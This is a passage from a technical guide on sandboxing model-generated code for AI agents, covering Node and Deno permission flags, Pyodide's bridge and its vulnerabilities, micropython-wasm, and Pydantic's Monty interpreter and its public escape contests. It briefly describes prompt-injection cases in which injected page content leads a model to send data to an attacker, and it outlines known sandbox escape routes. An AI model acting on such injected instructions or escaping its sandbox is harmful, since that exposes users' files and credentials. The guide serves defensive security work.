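Node.js gives a program all of its user's access unless someone starts it with `--permission`. This permission model first appeared in version 20.0.0 in April 2023 and became stable in version 22.13.0 in January 2025, according to Willison (2026), in *Deno is joining Cloudflare*. The current documentation, Node.js' *Permissions*, covers version 26.12.1. It lists files, the network, child processes, worker threads, native code, WASI and the debugger among the restricted features. A command for the grammar checker would look like this:

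```sh
node --permission \
  --allow-fs-read=/home/ana/letters \
  --allow-net checker.js
```

Node can limit file access to a directory, much as Deno does. If the checker uses installed packages, it also needs read access to their folder. As of October 2026, Node could not limit network access to particular hosts, so this checker can send Ana's letters anywhere. Node does not restrict access to environment variables either, so the host should start the checker with only the variables it needs.

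Node's documentation compares its permission model to a seat belt that keeps trusted code from accidentally changing files or using resources, and states that malicious code can bypass the restrictions. Node's security policy treats any code that someone runs with Node as trusted.

Several of the documented gaps would matter to an agent's host. Node follows symbolic links out of permitted directories. Its built-in database module may reach files that the file functions cannot. A restricted program can also make another Node process under the same user account open its debugging interface, and that process could be the agent itself.

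A program that already holds an open file can also keep using it even if the file is not on the permission list. Node's documentation treats this as a bypass, and Node disables a few operations on open files because it cannot match the files to a permitted path. In a capability system, giving a program an open file would be the normal way to grant it access. Likewise, a program that gives up a permission with Node's `permission.drop()` cannot get it back, but the call affects only later checks and does not close files or connections that are already open.

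Researchers have also found holes that Node's developers did not intend. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-55130* describes a flaw in four release lines that let programs escape the permitted directories through symbolic links. In March 2026, when the network restriction was still experimental, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-21711* reported that programs without network permission could still open channels to other processes on the same machine. Intruder lists a similar gap in Node 26 and rates it low severity.

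Some developers use the flags as one part of a stricter design. *secure-eval-worker* (Collina, 2026) is a library that runs generated JavaScript in a Node worker with few permissions and adds host functions for whatever else the code needs. For example, the code might receive `records.find(id)`, which looks up one record, instead of a general function for contacting any web address. The host keeps the database password. It must check each request, because otherwise the generated code could request another customer's record and make the host a confused deputy.

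A function like `records.find` is much closer to a capability than any flag is, but the barrier around it is weak because the worker shares a process with the host. Collina says the library does not fully isolate malicious code, and recommends a separate sandboxed process or container for risky code from many customers. Another library, isolated-function, runs each piece of agent-written JavaScript in a separate process and limits its memory, processor time and running time.

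### Where the flags help an agent

Permission flags work best against mistakes. *Quick and dirty semi-safe environments with Deno + Wasm* describes a home-made agent whose developer, harrylovescode, used Deno's file permissions to make sure the model could not delete files, but would not let other people run untrusted code in the same setup. This seems about right, because a model that writes a faulty clean-up script will call the ordinary file functions, which the runtime will block. The model is unlikely to hit a flaw in the permission checks by accident.

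The protection also takes little time and memory. In Deno 2.9, from mid-2026, a minimal program started in about 17 milliseconds, and a test server peaked at roughly 64 megabytes of memory. A host can therefore give most tools their own process and flags, which solves the problem of the grammar checker and the mail tool. The flags work the same way on Linux, macOS and Windows.

Developers disagree about how well Deno's permission flags protect against hostile code. tty5.dev quotes a Deno developer as saying that they mainly protect against "malicious code that isn't smart enough", and argues that the flags encourage people to run untrusted code without a proper sandbox. MacWright counters that Val Town ran users' code under the flags and had no security problem that it traced to them. Val Town never granted `--allow-run`, and it gave each program an artificial environment.

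Val Town's experience is good evidence that strict flags can contain strangers' code, but it comes from one company, which could have missed a breach. The process also still runs with all of its user's rights, so one serious bug in Deno or V8 can expose everything that user can access. For untrusted code, Deno advises combining limited permissions with workers, operating-system controls and a virtual machine or similar sandbox. Its hosted sandbox for agents uses virtual machines. For a tool from an unknown author, the flags should be one of several protections.

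Deno is also now a risky choice for new projects. In October 2026 Deno announced that its team was joining Cloudflare. The team will release bug fixes and security updates for another year and then stop developing the runtime. A fork called Ende keeps the permission model but has dropped support for npm packages, so many existing agent tools would not run on it unchanged. Node.js will run them, but its permission flags can't restrict network access to specific hosts and aren't guaranteed to stop malicious code.

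## Pyodide and MicroPython: Python compiled to WebAssembly

Models write a lot of Python, but Deno and Node.js can't run it directly, and the standard Python interpreter has no permission flags. One solution is to compile a Python interpreter to WebAssembly. How well this confines the code depends on the functions the host gives it. Pydantic and n8n both shipped versions that let Python code reach the surrounding JavaScript runtime, and both companies have since dropped those versions. A later attempt by Simon Willison gives Python code access to almost nothing by default.

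### An interpreter inside the sandbox

Developers can compile a Rust program directly to WebAssembly. Python is harder to compile because a program can create new code as text while it runs and execute it with `eval()`. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, explains that such languages need a full interpreter at run time. The host therefore loads a Python interpreter already compiled to WebAssembly and passes it the model's program as text.

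A Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly suits agents because it can run each new program without a compilation step. But it makes reviewing imports less useful. With a Wassette component, a reviewer can see whether a grammar checker imports network functions. An interpreter has the same imports whatever program it runs, so the host has to choose imports that are safe for every program.

Pyodide, the best-known interpreter of this kind, dates from 2018 and mainly runs Python in web browsers. Its developers compile CPython, the standard Python interpreter, with Emscripten, a toolchain that turns C programs into WebAssembly and JavaScript. *PEP 776* (Chatham, 2025), a Python design document, describes the output as a WebAssembly file that contains the compiled interpreter and a JavaScript file that starts it and implements its system calls, including those for file access.

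When a Python program opens a file, the interpreter therefore calls JavaScript, which looks the file up in its own file system. In a browser, that file system can exist entirely in memory. Under Node.js, the JavaScript can also connect it to real directories. Pyodide's command-line version connects the host's whole file system so that Python's usual package-management tools work. If Ana ran a model-written script this way, the script could open her SSH key with an ordinary `open()` call.

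### The bridge to JavaScript

Pyodide also includes a bridge that lets Python and JavaScript call each other, because a program in a browser needs JavaScript to draw on the screen, receive clicks or fetch a web page. *PEP 818* (Chatham, 2025) compares the bridge to Python's `os` module, which gives programs access to the operating system.

The bridge copies simple values, such as text and numbers, between Python and JavaScript. For most other JavaScript objects, it creates a proxy, a Python object that forwards every operation to the original. When Python calls a method on the proxy, JavaScript runs the method on the original object and returns the result.

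A proxy works much like a capability, since it both identifies an object and lets its holder use it. By default, Python can import the `js` module, a proxy for JavaScript's global object, and use the functions that the JavaScript runtime offers to any program. With this default, the host can withhold little from Python, although it could in principle provide a proxy for one harmless object and nothing else.

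WebAssembly still prevents Python code from reading or overwriting the JavaScript engine's memory, but the code can open a file or contact a website without that access by calling JavaScript.

Chatham's proposal describes Pyodide's platform as one of the few fully sandboxed platforms that can run Python. This is true in a browser, which also restricts the JavaScript on the page. On a server, Node.js normally gives JavaScript the same access as the user running it, and Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript extends that access to Python.

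Hosts can narrow the bridge with a setting called `jsglobals`. According to Pyodide's *JavaScript API*, it replaces the global object behind the `js` module with one the host chooses. This setting alone is not enough, because the bridge also includes a function that runs JavaScript source code.

### Pydantic's server inside Deno

In March 2025, Pydantic, which makes a widely used Python library for checking data, released mcp-run-python, an MCP server that let an agent run Python the model had just written. Willison (2025), in *MCP Run Python*, tried an example in which a user asks how many days lie between 1 January 2000 and 18 March 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a few lines that subtract one date from the other, sent them to the server, then reported the correct answer, 9,208.

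Pyodide needs a JavaScript runtime, and Pydantic chose Deno, a combination Willison had published earlier. In Willison's example, the agent's application started the server with three permission flags. `-N` allows connections to any network host, and `-R=node_modules` and `-W=node_modules` allow reading and writing only in that folder. MagicSlides' *Python Sandbox* (2025), which reproduces the project's early documentation, explains that Pyodide needed these permissions to download and store Python's standard library and packages.

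Deno grants permissions to a whole process, however, so code that used the bridge also had those permissions. A program for subtracting two dates could contact any site on the internet and write to the folder from which later runs would load their packages.

Pydantic later fixed the second problem by splitting the work between two Deno processes. The first installed the packages and could write to the folder. The second ran the untrusted Python and could only read the folder. This pattern makes sense for any runtime that needs more access to prepare a program than to run it.

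The fix didn't save the project, which Pydantic archived on 30 January 2026. In the notice at the top of Pydantic's *MCP Run Python*, the developers say that they found no safe way to run Python in Pyodide with reasonable latency. The copy of this notice in Glama's *MCP Run Python* gives their reasons in full. Python code in Pyodide can run arbitrary JavaScript, and so can do anything that the surrounding runtime can do. It can alter the runtime to change how later code runs, and it can read or write any file that the runtime has access to. It can also use up all the machine's memory, because Deno has no good way to limit it. (Python's objects are in WebAssembly memory, which Deno's heap limit doesn't cover.)

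The developers say Pyodide and Deno behave as advertised but were not designed as sandboxes for untrusted code. A host could deal with altered runtimes and exhausted memory by starting a new Deno process for every program, inside a container with a memory limit, and discarding it afterwards. But this would add latency, because every call would have to wait for Deno, Pyodide and the program's packages to load.

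In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2628* (2026) listed the open bridge as a vulnerability in mcp-run-python. The advisory warns that Python code could change how the server's other tools behave while the server appeared to work normally. No fix is likely, and the advisory tells users to stop using the package. Pydantic has moved on to Monty, its own Python interpreter, which starts with no access.

### n8n's Python node

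n8n is a tool for automating office work. Users build workflows from steps called nodes, such as one that reads incoming email and one that updates a spreadsheet. The Code node runs a program that the user supplies, and for Python programs it used Pyodide.

In December 2025, MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* (2025) recorded a flaw in this node, CVE-2025-68668, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. It affected every version from 1.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. Any user with permission to create or edit workflows could run commands on the server with n8n's own privileges. An n8n server typically stores credentials for many of a company's other services, so one user's Python step could put all those services at risk.

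MITRE classifies the flaw as a "protection mechanism failure", a broad category for defences that are missing or don't work. n8n's barrier around Python did not cover every route to the system outside, although its developers had already tried to close such routes. Yarn's *1.93.0 (2025-05-12)* (2025), a copy of n8n's changelog, includes an entry from around May 2025 for sandboxing Pyodide and preventing escapes through JavaScript. The versions released between that change and 2.0.0 were still vulnerable. Starting with a wide bridge and blocking the dangerous parts is unreliable because the developers have to find every dangerous part.

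OSV's advisory scores the flaw in Pydantic's mcp-run-python at only 5.8. The two scores assume different conditions for an attack, but the gap is also consistent with how much access code gained by escaping Pyodide. In mcp-run-python, it reached a Deno process with access to the network and one folder, while in n8n it gained all of the server's rights.

Grist, a spreadsheet program that uses Python for its formulas, made the same mistake by offering Pyodide as one way to run formulas from untrusted spreadsheets. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-24002 pyodide sandbox option is insecure*, this option was unsafe because Pyodide has no useful sandbox when it runs on Node.js.

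n8n removed Pyodide in version 2.0. According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, Python code now runs in ordinary Python inside a task runner, a separate process that executes code for the main server. The Python node requires the runner's external mode, which places the runner in a container of its own. Users had to check their existing programs, because the new node lacks some conveniences of the old one, such as the built-in variable `_input`.

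The task runner is also meant to restrict what Python code can do inside the process, but these restrictions have failed repeatedly. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) reported an escape from the runner's Python sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes another escape, caused by the sandbox leaving certain built-in Python objects too accessible. In June, GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) described a way to bypass the runner's check of a program's source code. On some servers, the bypass exposed environment variables.

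External mode limited the damage from the February escape by keeping the code inside the runner's container, according to Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape*. In internal mode, the later escape recorded by NVD could let an attacker take over the whole n8n server. Even in external mode, that attacker might have interfered with other users' tasks in the same runner. Giving up WebAssembly probably made n8n safer, because code that gets past the checks now runs in a container instead of the main server.

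### Willison's requirements

Willison came to the problem from plugins. He develops Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and its plugins run with all of the application's privileges. A faulty or malicious plugin can break the application or leak private data. He also wanted Datasette's agent to be able to run code. His post of June 2026 sets out what he needs from a sandbox:

- It installs from PyPI, the main Python package registry, with no extra steps for the user.
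- It limits memory and processor time.
- It gives code no files, or only files that the application has chosen for reading or writing.
- All network traffic goes through a layer that the application controls.
- Code inside can call selected host functions.
- It is robust, well documented and actively maintained.

mcp-run-python fell short on most of these. Users had to install Deno separately, memory had no reliable limit, and the bridge opened files and network access that the host never meant to give the Python code.

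Willison considered JavaScript engines, which browsers routinely use to run hostile code, but found them complicated and hard to embed in a Python application. He preferred Wasmtime, the WebAssembly runtime that Wassette also uses, because it has a maintained Python library. Pyodide needs a browser or Node.js and wouldn't run in Wasmtime, so he chose MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers. Another developer had proposed an experimental WASI build of it.

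### How micropython-wasm works

The resulting package, micropython-wasm, contains a 362-kilobyte WebAssembly file that Wasmtime runs inside the host's own Python process. There is no JavaScript around it, so there is no bridge. According to PyPI's *MicroPython packaged in WASM for wasmtime*, code starts without host directories, host environment variables or network functions. The host can add one read-only directory, which appears inside the sandbox as `/input`.

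Everything else has to go through host functions. The WebAssembly file imports one general function for calling the host, which takes the name of a Python function and its arguments as JSON. The host looks up the name among the functions it has registered, runs the function and returns the result as JSON. With this package, Ana's agent could let a generated program count the words in one letter:

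```python
from pathlib import Path
from micropython_wasm import MicroPythonSession

letter = Path("/home/ana/letters/bank.txt").read_text()

def read_letter():
    return letter

with MicroPythonSession(
    host_functions={"read_letter": read_letter}
) as session:
    session.run("words = read_letter().split()")
    print(session.run("print(len(words))").stdout)
```

`read_letter` takes no arguments, so the generated program can't request any other file. In effect, the function is a capability for reading this one letter. JSON can't carry an open file handle, but a function the host ties to one resource serves the same purpose. The host could also revoke access by having the function check a switch before it returns the text.

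The sandbox would be much weaker if the host registered `read_file(path)` instead, because the generated program could then request Ana's SSH key and make the host a confused deputy. The package's documentation warns against host functions that expose ambient authority. For web access, it suggests a function that fetches pages only from approved addresses and limits redirects, response size and time.

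Pyodide in Deno and MicroPython in Wasmtime both run as WebAssembly, but they import different functions from their hosts. Pyodide's imports give it access to the JavaScript runtime and everything that runtime is permitted to do, while MicroPython's give it access to a few WASI operations and whatever the host has registered. These imports determine what sandboxed code can reach, whatever its instruction format, so a developer evaluating a "WebAssembly sandbox" should first ask for the list of imports.

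### Keeping variables between runs

The second call in the example uses `words`, which the first call created. Keeping variables between calls took some work, because the WebAssembly file's only entry point starts the interpreter, runs one program and shuts the interpreter down, which erases all variables.

Willison's solution is to start one program that never finishes. It is a short loop, written in Python, that runs in a background thread of the host:

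1. The loop calls a host function to ask for the next piece of code.
2. If there is none, the host function doesn't return, so the interpreter waits in the middle of the call with its memory intact.
3. When the agent sends new code, the host function returns it as text.
4. The loop executes the text, reports through a second host function that it has finished, and asks for more.

The interpreter runs successive pieces of code as one long program, so variables, functions and imports survive from one piece to the next. Code that follows injected instructions in one run could therefore redefine a function that the next run depends on. Pydantic's developers had the same worry about Pyodide, where the change could affect the runtime outside the sandbox. Here the change stays within the session, and the host can remove it by closing the session. Different users or unrelated tasks should have separate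 sessions.

The package also offers a version without a background thread. It starts a new interpreter for each call and first reruns all the earlier code that succeeded. This restores the variables but also repeats any host calls in that code. If the first piece of code sent an email through a host function, the second call would send it again.

### Limits and trust

Wasmtime can cap the interpreter's memory. It limits processor time with "fuel", a budget that shrinks as the program executes instructions. A program that runs out of fuel stops with an error, which also ends the session and loses its variables. Willison set the default at 20 million units but isn't confident in the number, because the units are hard to relate to real work. The host can also set a time limit. The memory limit doesn't cover what Wasmtime itself or the host functions use, so the documentation advises running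 risky code from many customers in a separate process with operating-system limits.

Coding agents wrote most of Willison's package, including 78 lines of C that connect MicroPython to the host functions. He doesn't consider himself a C programmer, but he read those lines, had two models explain them and tested them heavily. He argues that a serious mistake in the C code would at worst make the program fail with an exception, because the code runs inside WebAssembly. That seems right for the C code, but it doesn't apply to the Python code outside WebAssembly, which receives the calls and runs with the host's full rights.

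Willison also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox. It had not succeeded when he wrote the post, though one model's failure is weak evidence of safety. He released the package as an alpha version and uses it himself, but he doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. He hopes that a company with a professional security team will adopt the approach and publish its own version. Of the requirements on his list, micropython-wasm does well on installation, network access and host functions. It can't grant write access to chosen files, and it is too new to count as robust.

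The choice of WebAssembly engine matters too. Willison (2026) has another project, pwasm, a WebAssembly engine that a coding agent wrote entirely in Python. It can also run MicroPython, but he says he wouldn't trust it at all.

### Packages and servers

MicroPython's main drawback is limited compatibility. It supports much of the Python language but only a small part of the standard library. The build in micropython-wasm can't compute a SHA-256 hash, for example, and lacks the `zlib` compression module. It also can't load NumPy or pandas, which model-written code usually uses for numerical work and tables, because they contain code compiled for CPython.

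Pyodide handles such packages much better, and in 2026 it became easier to extend. Its maintainers previously had to build and host more than 300 packages themselves and review every new one by hand. Since April, PyPI has accepted packages compiled for Pyodide under a standard called *PEP 783*, and Pyodide 314.0, released in June, can install them at run time. Willison (2026), in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, counted 28 projects that had published such packages by 13 June. Pydantic is among them, even though it no longer considers Pyodide a suitable sandbox. Some standard Python features still don't work in Pyodide, including threads, multiple processes and network sockets.

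Cloudflare still uses Pyodide on its servers to run customers' Python programs, and it accepts any package that Pyodide supports. To shorten start-up times, Cloudflare saves the memory of an interpreter that has already loaded and restores it for new programs. In Cloudflare's tests with common packages, its programs started 2.4 times as fast as on Amazon's Lambda service without Lambda's own snapshot feature, and three times as fast as on Google Cloud Run. Snapshots therefore resolve much of Pydantic's complaint about latency. Python code can still reach JavaScript through Pyodide's bridge, but Cloudflare built the JavaScript runtime on the other side to confine its customers' code.

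CPython's own Emscripten build doesn't yet have a bridge like Pyodide's, but Chatham's proposal would add one in Python 3.16. The proposal was revised in September 2026 and is still a draft. If it is accepted, a host that runs the Emscripten build under Node.js would face the same problem as n8n.

CPython's developers also maintain a WASI build, which needs no JavaScript. Brett Cannon's snarky.ca post *State of WASI support for CPython* (2026) reports that much of the recent work on the build has gone into making it easier to maintain. The WASI build would give a host the full Python language with WebAssembly imports nearly as narrow as MicroPython's. But the Pyodide packages that PyPI now accepts are built for Emscripten, so a host using WASI would still lack most packages that contain compiled code.

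## Monty: a Python interpreter that starts with no access

Pydantic replaced its Pyodide server with Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python. Its developers wrote it from scratch in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Monty has no built-in way to open a file, contact a website or read the host's environment variables. A program can do these things only through functions, objects and directories that the host supplies.

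Pydantic presented Monty in early 2026, claiming that "you probably don't need a full sandbox". A few months later an attacker broke out of it in a public contest, and Pydantic has since moved the interpreter out of the host process. Pydantic (2026) released the current version, 1.7.0, on 24 November and labels it "Production/Stable".

Pydantic built Monty for code mode. In one of its examples, an agent with three tools compares the weather in London and Paris. Calling the tools separately took four rounds with the model and 12.2 seconds. With Monty, the model wrote one program that called all three, which took two rounds and 9.1 seconds. Pydantic calls this saving modest and expects larger ones on more complex tasks.

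### An interpreter with parts left out

Standard Python reaches the operating system through many functions and modules, and n8n's repeated escapes show how hard it is to block them all. Monty's developers left out direct access to the operating system. Monty translates a program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and executes them one by one. None of these instructions opens a file. When a program calls `open()`, the interpreter stops and sends the request to the host, which either carries it out or refuses it. If the host hasn't granted access to any files, the call fails.

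According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, programs in Monty also cannot load native libraries or start other programs, the two main ways around Deno's permission checks. Programs can read the clock and get random numbers by default, as in Wasmtime. The host can freeze the clock, which stops a program from measuring how long operations take.

Monty and micropython-wasm give code similarly little access, but Monty normally runs as native code, without a WebAssembly sandbox around it. A memory error in the interpreter can therefore give an attacker control of the whole process. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) compiled Monty to WebAssembly. Pydantic now offers its own WebAssembly build for browsers and JavaScript hosts.

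### Calling one host function

Suppose a model writes a short program to find misspelt words in Ana's letter. The host gives it the text and one function, which looks up a word in a dictionary:

```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

code = """
unknown = []
for word in letter.lower().split():
    if not in_dictionary(word):
        unknown.append(word)
unknown
"""

dictionary = {"the", "bank", "closed", "my", "account"}

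def in_dictionary(word):
    return word in dictionary

with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        print(session.feed_run(
            code,
            inputs={"letter": "The bank clozed my account"},
            external_lookup={"in_dictionary": in_dictionary},
        ))
```

The program prints `['clozed']`. The model wrote the text in `code`, and the host supplies the rest. The generated code doesn't define `in_dictionary`, so Monty looks it up in `external_lookup` and finds the host's function. At each call, the generated code pauses while the host runs the function in ordinary Python, then continues with the result, `True` or `False`.

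The host function runs with all the host's rights, so it could query an online dictionary with an API key and return only the answers to the generated code. Under Wassette and Deno, the grammar checker had to hold that key itself.

As with micropython-wasm, a host function that reads any path or fetches any web address would undo the protection. Pydantic's demonstration comes close to this. Its agent collects prices from AI companies' websites, and the agent's code can call `open_page`, which opens a given web address in a browser. Unless the host checks the addresses, a page with injected instructions could lead the model to write code that sends data to an attacker as part of an address.

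### An object with one allowed method

The host can also pass in an object and choose which of its methods the generated code may call. Here the host has an object that can read Ana's letter or overwrite it:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from pydantic_monty import ClassInstance, Monty

class Letter:
    def __init__(self, path):
        self.path = path

    def read(self):
        return self.path.read_text()

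    def replace(self, text):
        self.path.write_text(text)

letter = Letter(Path("/home/ana/letters/bank.txt"))
read_only = ClassInstance(letter, allowed_methods={"read"})

with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        print(session.feed_run(
            "len(letter.read().split())",
            inputs={"letter": read_only},
        ))
```

The generated code counts the words in the letter. If it tried `letter.replace("")` or `letter.path`, it would get Python's error for a name that doesn't exist.

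The wrapped object is a capability because it identifies one letter and carries the right to read it. It is attenuated because it can only read the letter, while the host's own object can also overwrite it. The generated code can pass the reference between its own functions, but none of them can use it to overwrite the letter. They also can't use it to read Ana's SSH key, because `read` takes no path.

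Attenuation can fail if an allowed method returns a more powerful object. Suppose `Letter` had a method `folder()` that returned an object with write access to the whole directory. According to Pydantic's *Host Objects*, the call fails in Monty unless the developer has written a rule that wraps the returned object and lists what the code may do with it.

Developers can weaken this protection by allowing `'all'` methods instead of naming them. If someone later added a `delete` method to `Letter`, generated code could call it straight away.

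For programs that need several files, the host can share a directory as read-only, as read-write, or in a mode that keeps changes in memory and discards them afterwards. Monty's host library opens the directory once and finds every file relative to that handle, much as WASI does. A symbolic link in a downloaded repository therefore can't lead the code out of the directory, although it could under Deno or Node.js.

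The host supplies functions and directories each time it sends code to a session, so these grants don't accumulate as they do in Wassette's policy files. Wrapped objects stay in the host's memory until the session ends, but the host could revoke access to them earlier if their methods included an off switch.

### Pausing, deciding and resuming

Because generated code pauses at every outside call, the host can take its time over the answer. With the function `feed_start` in place of `feed_run`, the host gets control at each pause, along with the name of the requested function and its arguments. Suppose the model's program corrects Ana's letter and then calls `send_letter` with the bank's address and the new text:

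1. The program runs as far as the call and pauses.
2. The host prepares a message that shows Ana the address and the text.
3. Ana is away, so the host saves the paused program as a snapshot, a sequence of bytes that it can store like any other file.
4. Ana approves the next morning. The host loads the snapshot into a new session, possibly on another machine, and sends the letter.
5. The host passes the result to the program, which continues from the call with its variables intact.

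If Ana refuses, the host can return an error instead, and the program can respond to it.

Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that this works because a program in Monty has no open files, network connections or threads of its own, so everything needed to continue is in the interpreter's memory. In early 2026, Pydantic said a typical snapshot was under 10 kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a microVM.

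This approval is much narrower than a grant in Wassette, which also covers every later call. Ana approves one call and sees its actual arguments, though she can still misjudge the request.

A snapshot does not contain the host's functions, directories or objects. The host that loads it has to supply functions and directories again, and method calls on earlier host objects fail. Someone who stole the snapshot would get any data the program had already read, such as the text of the letter, but no access to Ana's files.

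Loading a snapshot from an unknown source is dangerous because Monty does not check who created it. A forged snapshot could crash the interpreter or request host calls that the original program never made. Pydantic advises hosts to keep snapshots in trusted storage or verify a signature before loading them.

Resuming can also repeat an action. If a remote server shuts down while the host is answering a call, the restored program makes the same call again, according to Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)*. The bank could therefore receive Ana's letter twice unless the host recognises the repeated request.

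### Limits on memory, time and calls

Pydantic gave up on Pyodide partly because it had no good way to limit memory. Monty can limit memory, time and the number of outside calls, but Pydantic's *Resource Limits* shows that most of the limits are off until the host sets them:

| What the host can limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Memory | No limit |
| Execution time for each piece of code | No limit |
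| Execution time between two host calls | No limit |
| Total time spent sleeping | No limit |
| Depth of nested function calls | 1,000 |
| Host calls and other pauses in a session | 1,000 |

Local sessions also have no overall deadline by default, so an endless loop could run until someone noticed it. For untrusted code, Pydantic recommends setting a deadline and at least one time limit.

Monty checks many large requests for memory before allocating it, so a program that tries to create a string of a trillion characters fails at once. The time limits count only the interpreter's own work, so waiting on a slow website doesn't use up the program's time.

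The clock stops during host calls, so without the limit on pauses, a program could repeat a refused call forever. The limit can also stop harmless programs. The spelling example makes one call per word, so it would fail on a letter of about a thousand words. A host function that accepted a list of words would avoid the problem and run faster.

The memory and time limits have gaps. The interpreter checks the clock only at certain points, so a long built-in operation can overrun, and the host then has to kill the process. Both time limits restart with each new piece of code, so the host has to cap a session's total time. The memory limit doesn't count some memory, such as the host's wrapped objects. After a memory or time limit stops a program, the interpreter's memory may be inconsistent, so Pydantic advises ending the session, but Monty doesn't do this automatically.

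Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine the May release and reported in *pydantic-monty investigation* that its time, memory and recursion limits appeared to work as advertised. This outside evidence is useful, but Pydantic has since reworked how it enforces the limits.

### What the language leaves out

In February 2026, Monty had no classes, `match` statements or `with` blocks, and only a handful of standard library modules. All three language features now work. Monty also includes parts of about thirty modules, among them `json`, `re`, `datetime`, `csv` and `hashlib`. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, the main gaps are now:

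- generator functions, which use `yield` to produce values one at a time (the documentation on snapshots already describes them, so a later release will probably add them)
- the `del` statement
- decorators on methods, including the common `@property` and `@classmethod`
- exception types that a program defines for itself
- some common modules, such as `enum`, `string`, `logging` and `urllib`
- third-party packages

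Pydantic has permanently excluded a few modules, such as `socket` and `subprocess`, because they would breach the sandbox. Many others are missing only because Pydantic hasn't written them yet.

Most gaps produce a clear error, often before any code runs, so the model can try another approach. Monty can also check a program's types before running it, which catches calls to missing functions.

Differences that produce no error are more worrying, because the model gets no sign that its code needs correcting. In standard Python, a class can define `__bool__` to decide when its objects count as false. Monty ignores this method and treats every such object as true. If a generated program defined a shopping basket that should count as false when empty, the test `if basket:` would pass for an empty basket, and the program might place an order.

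Pydantic says that Monty will probably never support third-party packages. The host can instead run a package itself and offer parts of it to generated code, as Pydantic's price-collecting agent does with Beautiful Soup, a library for extracting data from web pages. The host controls what the code can do with the library, but a developer has to write and maintain the connection. This is reasonable for a few functions, but Pyodide or a container is more practical for open-ended data analysis with pandas.

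### Three public contests

Pydantic ran three contests in which anyone could send Python code to a Monty server and try to break out. Before the first contest, Pydantic noted that several people seemed to have tried hard to escape and that nobody had succeeded.

Round one, in April 2026, offered $5,000 for reading a secret on the server. Pydantic received 65 claims for the prize and almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses. In under 48 hours, Owen Kwan of Veria Labs escaped from the interpreter and read the secret from an environment variable.

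The cause was a memory-safety error in a small part of Monty written in "unsafe" Rust, where the compiler's usual guarantees do not apply, combined with a mistake in the garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs. Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16 and reviewed the rest of the unsafe code.

Stanislav Fort of AISLE received $300 for a weakness in the server's simulated file system. Probably in the same incident, a participant wrote text to the secret file's path, and others read it and thought they had won. Pydantic traced the problem to an interface so confusing that its own designer had misused it. The interpreter worked as intended, but the host granted too much access, a mistake that developers who know Monty less well could easily make.

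*Hack Monty 2* (Colvin, 2026) announced round two on 30 May with a $10,000 prize. Prefect and Hugging Face, two companies that use Monty to run model-written code, helped pay for it. The round lasted until August. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped or read either secret, though participants found crashes and problems with resource limits.

Round three ran for the rest of August, with a prize of up to $20,000. Participants connected to a remote server that gave each connection its own process. Pydantic's *Hack Monty* lists limits of 10 mebibytes of memory and five seconds of execution per session, with no second sandbox behind the interpreter. Pydantic also offered to pay anyone who crashed the server itself or reached files outside a shared directory.

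The result of round three does not seem to be public. Pydantic says on its product page that the round ran through August but gives no outcome. It has since released version 1, which it had planned to do after the round. The release makes an unrepaired escape less likely, but it doesn't show that nobody succeeded.

More than two months without an escape in round two is encouraging. But the number of requests is a poor measure of how thoroughly people searched, since one script can send thousands of similar programs. Monty has also gained classes, many modules and other features since the spring, any of which could contain new flaws. Pydantic now pays for reported vulnerabilities continuously.

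### Out of the host's process

Pydantic originally argued that full sandboxes start with full access and then try to remove the dangerous parts, while Monty starts with no access and adds what a task needs. Monty also ran inside the agent's own process, so it needed no container or paid outside service. Pydantic measured a start-up time of about 4 microseconds, compared with 195 milliseconds for Docker and a second or more for online sandbox services. It said its argument applied to many uses but not all, and acknowledged that full sandboxes let models do much more.

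This is a good argument about authority, because keeping a program away from Ana's files doesn't require a virtual machine. It is weaker on isolation, because the original Monty shared a process with the agent. Pydantic quotes Prefect giving this as its reason for sponsoring round two: "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise".

By August 2026, Pydantic had moved the interpreter into separate worker processes, mostly to make it more reliable. A crash while reading, checking or running a program now ends only the worker. Pydantic can also measure memory more accurately, kill a worker when its time limit fails to stop it, and run many workers at once. Only Rust applications can still run the interpreter in their own process.

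Workers also start with almost no environment variables, so a flaw that leaks a worker's memory should not reveal the host's API keys. The host treats everything a worker sends back as untrusted. But by default, a worker serves up to 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, so an attacker who took over a worker could see later users' data. Pydantic advises using a fresh worker for every session when users do not trust each other.

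A local worker is still an ordinary process, and Pydantic states that no container, system-call filter or virtual machine surrounds it. Code that escaped into a worker on Ana's computer could open her SSH key. On Linux, it could usually also read the agent's environment variables through the operating system's files, so an attack like Kwan's might still succeed.

Running the workers on another machine addresses this more directly, and here Pydantic's reason is security. An attacker who escapes Monty gets the machine running it, but the agent and its credentials are on a different machine. Pydantic sells a server for this purpose as a container image, which adds isolation by the operating system. A remote worker may also run standard Python with no language-level sandbox, but then the container or virtual machine around it provides all the protection.

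In Pydantic's *Monty*, a new session and ten short commands take 1.2 milliseconds with local workers and 6.6 with remote ones, compared with about 900 for Docker. The Docker comparison favours Monty because its workers are already running, while each Docker container starts from scratch. Remote workers add only a few milliseconds, which hardly matters next to a model call that takes seconds, so an agent that reads strangers' emails or web pages should use them, on a machine that holds no secrets.

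## Cloudflare Dynamic Workers: one isolate per generated program

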